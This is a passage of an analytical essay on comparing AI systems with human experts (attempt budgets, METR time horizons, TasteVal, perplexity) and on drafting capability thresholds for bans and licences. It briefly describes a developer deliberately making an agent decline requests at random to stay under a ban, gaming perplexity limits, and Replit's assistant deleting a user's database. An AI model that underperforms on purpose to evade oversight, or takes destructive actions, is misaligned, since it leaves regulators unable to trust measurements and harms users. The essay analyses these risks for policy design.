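In the first section's example, a weaker system beat an expert because it had ten attempts to the expert's one. To measure that advantage, let p be the system's success rate on a task and q the expert's. With independent attempts and a perfect selector, the number of system attempts that matches one expert attempt is

k = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p).

In the example, the system succeeds 30% of the time and the expert 60%, so k is about 2.6, and ten attempts by the system are equivalent to about four by the expert.

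Giving both sides the same budget removes that advantage, but the winner can depend on whether the budget is set in time or money. Suppose the system needs 10 minutes and $100 of computing per attempt, while the expert needs two hours and costs $200 per attempt.

| Both sides get the same | System's attempts per expert attempt | System succeeds | Expert succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 1 | 30% | 60% |
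| Spending | 2 | 51% | 60% |
| Working time | 12 | 99% | 60% |

Giving experts and models the same number of attempts compares their skill per try, which is the relevant measure when a task allows only one, as surgery often does. But an attempt may not involve the same amount of work for both. An expert who spends two hours on a problem may try and drop several approaches in a single attempt, while a model may use only the first approach it generates.

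Equal time matters when there is a deadline. Working time can be much longer than time on the clock, because a developer can run many copies of a system at once. In two hours on the clock, 1,000 copies could make 12,000 attempts while the expert makes one. An evaluator who wants equal time to limit both sides has to add up the hours of all the copies.

Comparing the system and the expert at equal cost is closest to the choice an employer faces, though the result can change with prices. If the system's price fell from $100 to $66 an attempt, the expert's $200 fee would buy three attempts instead of two, enough to put the system ahead.

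Independent repeat attempts are hard to get from people because, unlike a model that can start each run afresh, a person remembers the problem and may learn from earlier mistakes. Evaluators can avoid this by giving the task to several people, but that measures something different, as the first table shows. Ten experts with one try each are a stronger comparator than one expert with ten tries, because the group may include someone unusually skilled.

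METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure capability, treats the human's and the agent's scores as functions of spending. Running an agent n times and keeping the best result is then one way to use its budget, and a comparison at equal spending already includes the cost of all n runs. METR adds that the budget should cover every cost, including experiments. Ideally, both sides should also know their budget and the scoring rule in advance, because someone with a week plans differently from someone with a day.

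Costs also affect how to interpret a trend. Ord points out that if the cost of running agents grows faster than their time horizons, agents become less competitive with people even as they handle longer tasks. One estimate suggests that this hasn't happened so far. In that estimate, running a frontier model on a task at its 50% horizon costs roughly 3% of the human cost, and this share has not risen as horizons have grown.

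### Small and large budgets

METR's RE-Bench (2024), a set of machine-learning research tasks, was an early comparison of people and AI agents at equal time budgets. Agents did better than people when time was short but worse when there was more of it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?* reports that with eight hours, leading models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 scored between the 10th and 40th percentiles of professional machine-learning researchers. Taking the best of several independent runs raised their ranking considerably, but not to the level of the top experts.

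The models are long out of date, but the pattern explains how two honest evaluators can disagree. The agents made quick progress and then levelled off, while people kept improving their results, so an evaluator who compared them early would have judged the agents better, and one who compared them later would have favoured the people.

METR (2026) later proposed a measure based on the crossover. Its "expenditure horizon", introduced in July, is the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress than the human only on budgets below that. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or very roughly $2,500. After spending more than $10,000 on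 agents, METR put their expenditure horizons at between $0 and $3,000.

Running an agent again would not necessarily double its gains. METR suggests that agents may be limited in the kinds of improvement they can find, in which case these attempts would also be correlated and a second run would add little.

The experiment also shows how keeping the best result can mislead. METR recorded each run's best score so far, but training times vary by chance, so the best score was partly luck. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress until METR retested their final programs and found no improvement, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains.

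These horizons are small compared with the estimated $250,000 of human effort that, according to The Decoder, had gone into the contest. METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, according to the same article, so the results provide little evidence about the leading agents of late 2026. The human curve is also an estimate, since METR did not pay anyone to compete with the agents on the same budget.

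An expenditure horizon exists only while people still outperform agents at large budgets. Once agents lead at every budget, the two curves no longer cross, and METR suggests instead measuring how much more a human would have to spend than an agent to reach a given score.

### TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) use a similar ratio in *TasteVal*, with computing time in place of money. They tested "experimental research taste", the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. A person or model proposed each experiment in words, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carried out all of them. The agent was not told whether its instructions came from a human or a model. Differences in programming skill therefore had little effect on the comparison.

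The eight tasks included selecting training data, training language models and modelling human preferences. Each attempt could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours and had to finish within 120 hours of elapsed time. The main result is a "compute multiplier". If the best expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the experts to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. Each model made six attempts per task, and its multiplier averages all six. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of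 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

TasteVal compares the AI's typical performance with the humans' peak, the opposite of comparing an AI's best of k attempts with one human attempt. That makes Opus 5.5's lead more impressive. But with 24 experts across eight tasks, there were only three experts per task on average. If n people are a random sample of a profession and each makes one attempt, the best attempt is on average better than a fraction n/(n + 1) of the attempts the whole profession would make. For three people, that is the 75th percentile. The result is therefore good evidence that Opus 5.5 does better than a typical expert on these tasks, but much weaker evidence that it does better than the best experts in the world.

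The budgets allowed equal chip time, but an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average and an expert's run $9,123, mostly in salary. For the price of one expert run, a laboratory could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best result, which Jaffe and Sherburn say could improve performance significantly. However, those 32 runs would use up to 1,280 chip-hours, so the experts could fairly ask for more chip time too.

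Other features of the test favour the models. The tasks give quick, clear scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts never attempted this harder version, so 0.54 is a lower bound on the model's multiplier against people working under the same conditions. The strongest experts were also better at telling real improvements from chance. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

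The choice of human baseline may affect when models overtook experts less than it affects the size of their lead. Compute multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, so if the experts had been twice as efficient, models would have caught up roughly three months later. Progress looks slower when measured by final quality rather than efficiency. The models' final scores relative to the best expert, measured from a weak starting solution, have doubled every 14.6 months.

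### A time horizon relative to people

METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, but it uses a fixed success rate, such as 50%, regardless of how often people succeed. A proposal on the forum LessWrong would replace this fixed rate with the human success rate. The resulting "human-relative time horizon" is the task length up to which a system is more reliable than the people METR measured.

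The calculation rewrites METR's fitted curve so that, for a task of d minutes, the natural logarithm of the odds of success is α + β·log₂(d). Here α sets performance on very short tasks, and the slope β is negative. With α_h and β_h for people, the curves for people and a model cross at

d = 2^((α_h − α) / (β − β_h)).

The following figures use the fitted values for people (2.55 and −0.39) and for GPT-5 (4.1 and −0.58).

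| Task length | People METR measured | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 56% | 66% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% |

GPT-5's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeded half the time, was 2.3 hours. The 50% horizon of METR's human participants was 98 minutes, and GPT-5 was more reliable than they were on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. Requiring GPT-5 to succeed half the time on four-hour tasks before calling it human-level would therefore hold it to a higher standard than the participants met.

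The measure becomes unstable when the two slopes are nearly equal, because the formula divides by their difference. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of −0.40, almost the same as the human slope, and its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. Both curves predict almost certain failure on a task of that length, so the crossing point has no practical meaning.

Changing the assumed human success rate can change which model ranks higher. The fitted human curve gives a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people would have succeeded 50% of the time, and the rest of the curve is adjusted to match, Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon drops to 35.9 minutes. The horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, drops from 440 minutes to 39.4, slightly ahead of Opus 4.5. The projected date at which models overtake people at every task length changes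 much less, from early to late 2026.

The crossing point also depends on both curves keeping their shape. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the time a task takes people, so extending a curve far beyond the tasks people attempted is risky. Comparing success rates at a stated length, such as four hours, is safer than reporting where two nearly parallel curves meet, but it still requires measuring well how often people succeed.

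### What a human baseline should record

METR bases a task's length only on the people who finished it. If one person completes a task in two hours and two others give up after six hours, METR counts it as a two-hour task. METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But some failures mean that a task is harder than the successful times suggest. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, counting failed human attempts raised models' time horizons by 28–47%.

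Counting human failures therefore makes AI look better, but recruiting stronger people can make it look worse. METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster than its participants. Using their times would shorten the measured task lengths, and so the models' horizons. If stronger people tended to take the harder tasks, the measured trend could be wrong as well as the levels. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. METR wrote in January 2026 that most of its longer tasks had estimated rather than measured human times.

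Motivation also affects the human baseline. On one SuperGLUE test, human participants earned an average of $3.60 an hour, which Declerck and colleagues suggest may partly explain why AI systems did so much better. If people give up early because the pay is poor, their scores don't show what an expert can do. A report that states the pay, any bonuses and the time limit lets readers judge whether the score reflects people's best effort or something closer to their typical performance.

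Without repeat attempts by the same person, an evaluator can't tell whether a high score came from skill or luck, and so can't separate the two sources of variation in the first table. The evaluator also can't calculate a human pass^k or compare people's consistency with an agent's. Because people may remember a task they have already tried, evaluators can instead give each person several different tasks of similar difficulty.

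Many benchmarks record far less than this. An audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) covered 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and only one of those gave a time limit. People and models may also answer different questions. On one SuperGLUE test, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the set the systems had to complete.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them and what resources they could use. Evaluators must also report any differences between the human and AI tests. They must justify summarising the human results with anything other than the average or the measure they used for the model. This rule would allow a developer to compare a model's best of ten attempts with the average human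 result without explaining the mismatch.

Good baselines are expensive. At $9,123 a run, one attempt by each of TasteVal's 24 experts would cost about $219,000. Jaffe and Sherburn would need nine experts per task, at about $660,000, to raise the expected best attempt from the 75th percentile to the 90th. Reaching the 99th would take 99 experts per task and about $7.2 million, for only eight tasks and with no repeat attempts.

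## Which standard a capability threshold should use

After choosing a human baseline, a regulator still has to decide which of an AI system's results to compare with it. There are reasonable arguments for using peak performance, typical performance or reliability, and the choice depends largely on what the threshold is for.

### The case for peak performance

The argument for banning the development of a system because of its best results runs as follows:

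1. A ban on development has to take effect before the system does serious harm.
2. Some serious harms need only one success.
3. A system that succeeds at least once in k attempts can supply that success to anyone who can make k attempts and recognise the result.
4. Therefore the ban should apply once a system succeeds at least once in k attempts.

Few supporters of a ban would dispute the first premise. The second is true only of some tasks. Breaking one cipher can do great damage, but running a power grid well for one day achieves very little, so the argument supports a peak threshold only for tasks where a single success can do great damage. We can accept the third premise, but k needs a limit here, as it did in the argument about ability, or the ban would cover systems that nobody fears.

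One way to limit k is to tie it to an attacker's budget. If an attempt costs $10 and the clause assumes an attacker with $1 million, then k is 100,000, and a system has an even chance of at least one success if it succeeds on about 0.0007% of attempts. This threshold is definite, but it changes with prices. If the price drops to $1 per attempt, the same money buys a million attempts and the required success rate falls to a tenth of what it was. A finished model could therefore become illegal because chips got cheaper. The danger would have grown too, so this is no reason to reject a budget in money. A legislature might still prefer to fix k and revise it every year.

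Testing is a harder problem. Suppose the clause covers any system with at least a 50% chance of success in k attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a system falls below that threshold, a tester needs about 4.3 times k attempts without a single success. That is 44 attempts per task when k is 10, and 432,000 when k is 100,000, which would cost $4.3 million per task at $10 an attempt. A tester who stops after 1,000 failures can't rule out a success rate of 0.3%, at which an attacker with 100,000 attempts would be practically certain to succeed. A peak threshold is therefore workable when k is modest. When k is very large, a test with no successes is weak evidence of safety unless the tester spent more than the attacker would.

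### The case for typical performance

Two competent testers should get the same answer from a legal test, and pass@1 makes this easier than the other measures because it requires no choice of k and no selector. One attempt at each of about 400 representative tasks is enough to estimate it to within five percentage points. It also reflects ordinary use, since most people ask once and work with the answer they get.

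A low pass@1 average can hide rare, decisive results. A system that finds a serious software flaw on 2% of attempts looks far worse than an expert who finds one on 30%, but in 50 attempts it has a 64% chance of finding at least one. A defender of pass@1 can reply that hacking, biological weapons and other dangerous specialities should have separate rules, which can count the best of many attempts. This works if officials can list the decisive tasks in advance, but it offers little protection against a general system that turns out to be good at something nobody listed.

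It is also unclear what counts as a single attempt. A developer could sell a model that usually fails on a single attempt, and customers could write a short program that runs it ten times and keeps whichever answer passes a test. The model alone would stay below the threshold, but the customers' version might not. Testers can address this by measuring the best version that a customer of ordinary skill could build. They then need to decide how many attempts that version may make and how it picks among them, so pass@1 loses much of the simplicity that made it appealing.

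### The case for reliability

People who worry about AI taking over experts' work usually have in mind systems that nobody is watching. That suggests a different argument:

1. The ban is aimed at systems that can replace experts without supervision.
2. A system can't replace experts without supervision unless it rarely fails.
3. Therefore the ban should not apply to a system that often fails.

Premise 1 is the weak point, because an incompetent agent with access to a company's servers is a worry even if it couldn't replace an expert. People do leave unreliable agents unsupervised, as happened when Replit's assistant deleted a user's database. The argument would exempt such agents because they are unreliable.

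A reliability threshold would also take effect late. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, an agent's 99% time horizon would reach 27 hours roughly two years after its 50% horizon did. By then the developer would have trained, copied and perhaps sold the system.

A developer could even keep a system erratic on purpose to avoid a ban. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99.9% of tasks and the ban starts at 99%. If the developer makes the agent decline 5% of requests at random, its measured success rate falls to about 95% and the ban no longer applies. A customer who repeats each declined request once still succeeds more than 99.6% of the time.

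Market pressure partly deters developers from spoiling a product, because customers pay for reliability and may leave. But this pressure hardly applies to a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research, because the staff know about the defect and can work around it. Testers could ignore declined requests and count only wrong answers, but they would then also need to spot subtler defects.

### What the threshold is for

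Reliability is a poor trigger for a ban, because a developer whose system would be banned at a 99% success rate benefits from failing the test. The law can remove this incentive by reversing the burden of proof and making reliability a requirement for a licence instead. A developer that must show a 99% success rate before running a system unsupervised benefits from passing the test, and an erratic system remains restricted.

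For a ban on development, the right standard depends on how bad it would be to fail to stop a dangerous system compared with stopping a safe one. If it would be 20 times as bad, the regulator should act whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the regulator should wait until danger is more likely than not. Supporters of an early trigger think the harm may be irreversible. Opponents point to delayed medicines, or to rivals who won't stop. Much of the disagreement about peak and typical performance is about how the two mistakes compare, which benchmarks can't settle.

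Before permitting unsupervised use, a licensing authority should have evidence about failures, including how much harm each could do and whether an opponent could provoke one. It should assess serious failures separately, as the Princeton researchers did, and not average them with the rest.

Forecasts of job losses need something else again. Suppose an employer lets an AI system try each task first, has someone check the result, and gives the task to an expert if the attempt failed. Let p be the success rate, c the cost of the attempt, v the cost of the check and H the cost of having the expert do the task. If the check catches every failure, the employer saves money whenever

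c + v < pH.

Suppose an expert charges $300 for a task, an AI attempt costs $20 and checking it costs $60. If the AI succeeds 46% of the time and the expert does the task whenever it fails, the average cost is $242, a saving of 19%. The experts' time, including the checks, falls by about a quarter. An AI system can thus reduce the demand for experts while it still fails more than half the time. Forecasters would miss this if they waited for expert-level reliability, or if they looked at the success rate without the price of checking.

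### Intelligence and autonomy in a three-part ban

One way to fit the standards to Aguirre's three-part criterion would be to put peak performance under intelligence and reliability on long tasks under autonomy. Intelligence would then describe how good a system's work can be, and autonomy would describe how long it can work unsupervised.

On its own, this division would cover some unintended systems. For example, a system might prove a hard theorem once in 1,000 attempts and also process insurance claims for days without a mistake. It has expert-level peaks and is reliable over long tasks, but it doesn't do expert work reliably on its own. The clause should therefore require both properties on the same kind of work and with the same set-up. The set-up matters because if a person had to read 1,000 drafts to find the proof, the system reached its peak only with human help, so the proof is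 weak evidence that it is autonomous.

The division would also fail to cover some dangerous systems. A financial trading bot that runs without oversight has strong autonomy in Aguirre's sense even if it trades badly. If autonomy required a 99% success rate, an agent that worked alone for a week at a time and ruined one project in ten would not legally count as autonomous. The clause would follow the definition more closely if it measured autonomy by how long a system works without human intervention and stated the required success rate separately.

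A drafter might instead include reliability in the definitions of both intelligence and autonomy. Intelligence could mean completing week-long expert projects 80% of the time, and autonomy could mean completing week-long projects without help 80% of the time. A system that passed the first test unaided would then also pass the second, so the three-part test would in effect have two parts. Repeating a condition does not change which systems an all-or-nothing ban covers, but regulators would lose a warning, because a single improvement, such as better recovery from errors, would take a system past both thresholds at once. The repetition would be more harmful if duties increased with the number of strong properties, since one ability would be counted twice.

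Peak performance can reasonably count as part of intelligence if the number of attempts is limited and no person chooses among them. Reliability fits less well as part of autonomy. The success rate should appear only once and apply to work the system does alone.

### Three draft clauses and AI research

AI research is a good test case because it matters so much to the proposed ban. Aguirre calls the point where AI systems match the competence of human AI researchers "a critical threshold", after which he expects progress to accelerate and probably run away.

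In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how well its coding agents do this work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August 1 and October 18, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

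A capability threshold could, for example, use one of three clauses. The first applies to a system that completes at least half of a set of research tasks when it has ten attempts at each and an automatic check picks the answer. The second requires the system to complete half the tasks with one attempt at each, and the third raises that to nine in ten.

| | Tasks of 2–4 hours (46%) | Monitoring training runs (79%) | Inference and serving code (25%) |
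|---|---|---|---|
| Half, with ten attempts | Very probably covered | Covered | Uncertain |
| Half, with one attempt | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Nine in ten, with one attempt | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The top row is partly inferred, because OpenAI's figures don't measure what repeated attempts would add. With ten attempts, a rate of 46% could stay at 46% or rise as high as 99.8%, depending on how success is spread across tasks. To reach 50%, the nine extra attempts would need to solve only about one in 13 of the tasks that failed the first time. For serving code, the possible range is 25% to 94%. These estimates assume a good automatic check, which much research lacks.

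The appropriate standard also depends on the kind of work. Engineers can test serving code, so they may be able to use an agent that succeeds only 25% of the time. When an agent misses a problem in a training run, no test reveals the failure, so nobody knows to try again. The agent that succeeds 79% of the time on training runs may therefore need closer supervision than the one that succeeds 25% of the time on serving code.

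The clauses would also take effect at different times. Between March and October, the agents' odds of success on the two-to-four-hour tasks nearly tripled, from 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the agents would reach a 50% success rate in about a month and 90% in about 16 months. If one legislature used the second clause and another used the third to regulate the same work, they would begin to act more than a year apart.

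None of the three clauses takes account of how often people succeed, and adding that could reverse a verdict. By METR's fitted curve, the people it measured would complete about 41% of three-hour tasks, so a clause that required only a better success rate than theirs might cover OpenAI's agents at 46%. The two sets of tasks differ, and people often failed METR's tasks for unrelated reasons, so this comparison is only a warning. People's success rate also depends as much on the pass mark as on who takes part. METR's RE-Bench collected 71 eight-hour attempts at machine-learning research problems from 61 experts. The experts scored above zero in 82% of the attempts, but matched or beat METR's own strong solution in only 24%.

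OpenAI's estimates would also make an awkward legal test because they come from ordinary work. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If staff hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate can stay below 50% while the agents get much better. A company that wanted to avoid the second clause could encourage staff to do this.

The method of counting successes is also open to dispute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post that used an earlier version of the method, had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded and left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of the results. If the classifier couldn't judge 30 tasks in 100 and found success in 46% of the other 70, the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The post also reports that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour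 tasks over the previous six months. Under a clause that omitted "without human intervention", over twice as many of those tasks would therefore have counted as successes.

Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its research and development that AI performs. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by the company's own models. This share depends on how the company uses Claude as well as on what Claude can do, so a laboratory could lower it by giving tasks back to people without changing the model. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures from inside the company, which would help keep the reporting honest, but the figures would still depend partly on how the company uses Claude.

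### What developers and governments count now

Some developers state the number of attempts in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. For the April 2025 card on o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each of its hacking exercises and reported pass@12. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports scores on two sets of hacking exercises, about 100% at pass@30 on Cybench and 66% at pass@1 on CyberGym. Counting many attempts is reasonable here because an attacker can also make many. But part of the difference between the two Anthropic scores may come from the 29 extra attempts, so a legislator comparing them could overestimate how much easier Cybench is than CyberGym.

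The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review written for governments, describes time horizons at an 80% success rate and puts them at about half an hour for software tasks. METR's headline figures use a looser standard of 50%, at which GPT-5's horizon was more than five times as long as at 80%. Readers of the report and readers of METR's chart could therefore have formed very different ideas of the same model.

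### Limits by perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a measure that avoids attempts altogether. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is the company's chief scientist. A tester gives the model a passage of N tokens that it has never seen and records the probability pᵢ that it gave to each token that actually came next. Then

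log-perplexity = −(1/N) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A lower value means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. The model doesn't have to write anything, so there are no lucky attempts to average out and no selector to choose.

Pachocki argues from the link between prediction and compression. A model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. He regards training a model to predict text as the source of its intelligence, which other methods mostly make use of. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central proposal that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross one until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of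 roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman explicitly called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Perplexity can be used to rank models, but nobody has shown which value corresponds to an expert researcher. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity.

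OpenAI's data show both the appeal of the measure and its main fault. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes results for 13 models since GPT-3.5 on unpublished code from the company. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A regulator would want to know about such a change. But Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, and a limit on perplexity would have missed it.

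Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this a central objection. In response, he published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers perplexity an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. But it ignores the reinforcement learning that follows. He adds that developers could easily game a limit on perplexity, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

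Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* quantifies the first objection. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best models' capability did overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if a cap pushed all the effort into later training.

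A fair limit would also need a common unit. Models divide text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.70, the second has 0.54 and appears to have passed a limit that the first has only just reached. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference, and OpenAI employees replied that this adjustment would be easy.

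Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. One commenter on Davidmanheim's post thinks a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity while barely affecting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that this would be trivial to do on a known set of text, but thinks most other measures would be easier to game.

Perplexity is averaged over all tokens, so it can hide a decisive improvement. Suppose a 1,000-token proof depends on ten difficult tokens, and a new model raises the probability of each from 1% to 50%. The log-perplexity of the proof falls by only 0.04, but the chance of getting all ten right rises from 1 in 10²⁰ to about 1 in 1,000, which is usable with a proof checker. Measuring perplexity can therefore show that a model has changed, even before the later stages of training begin, but a regulator would still need to test what the model can do.

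### What a usable clause must specify

A clause that refers to expert-level ability still needs to specify the attempt budget, the selector, the human baseline, the task length and the required success rate. The values below illustrate how these might differ between a ban on developing AI researchers and a licence to let them work unsupervised.

| | Ban on development | Licence for unsupervised work |
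|---|---|---|
| Attempt budget | $10,000 of computing per task | One attempt |
| Selector | Automatic tests only | None |
| Human baseline | Median score of practising researchers | The same |
| Task length | 40 hours | 8 hours |
| Required success rate | 50% | 99%, with 95% confidence |

The budget for the ban includes every failed attempt and the cost of running the tests. A fixed sum lets the developer choose between one long attempt and many short ones, as a real user would. Automatic selection keeps human expertise out of the result, but someone still has to audit the successful attempts for cheating. Someone other than the developer should write the tests, because the developer would have a reason to write ones that reject good work.

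The human baseline sets the pass mark in both columns. A median is cheaper to measure than the level of the best researchers, and it brings the ban into effect sooner. A legislature that meant "top human expert" would have to say so and pay for a much larger sample. The legislature should also decide whether the researchers may use their own AI tools, because a baseline that rises with each new tool could postpone the ban indefinitely.

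If the pace METR found continues, the best public models will reach the 40-hour threshold on tasks with checkable answers about two months after METR's November 2026 report. With $10,000 of repeated attempts, they might already reach it. They are probably further from it on open-ended research, so the choice of tasks could matter more than whether the threshold is 40 hours or 80.

The licence would be hard to test. Showing a 99% success rate with 95% confidence takes 299 successes in a row, or 473 attempts if one fails. Even a baseline of one timed human attempt at each of 299 eight-hour tasks would take 2,392 hours of researchers' time, nearly as much as METR collected for its original study of time horizons.
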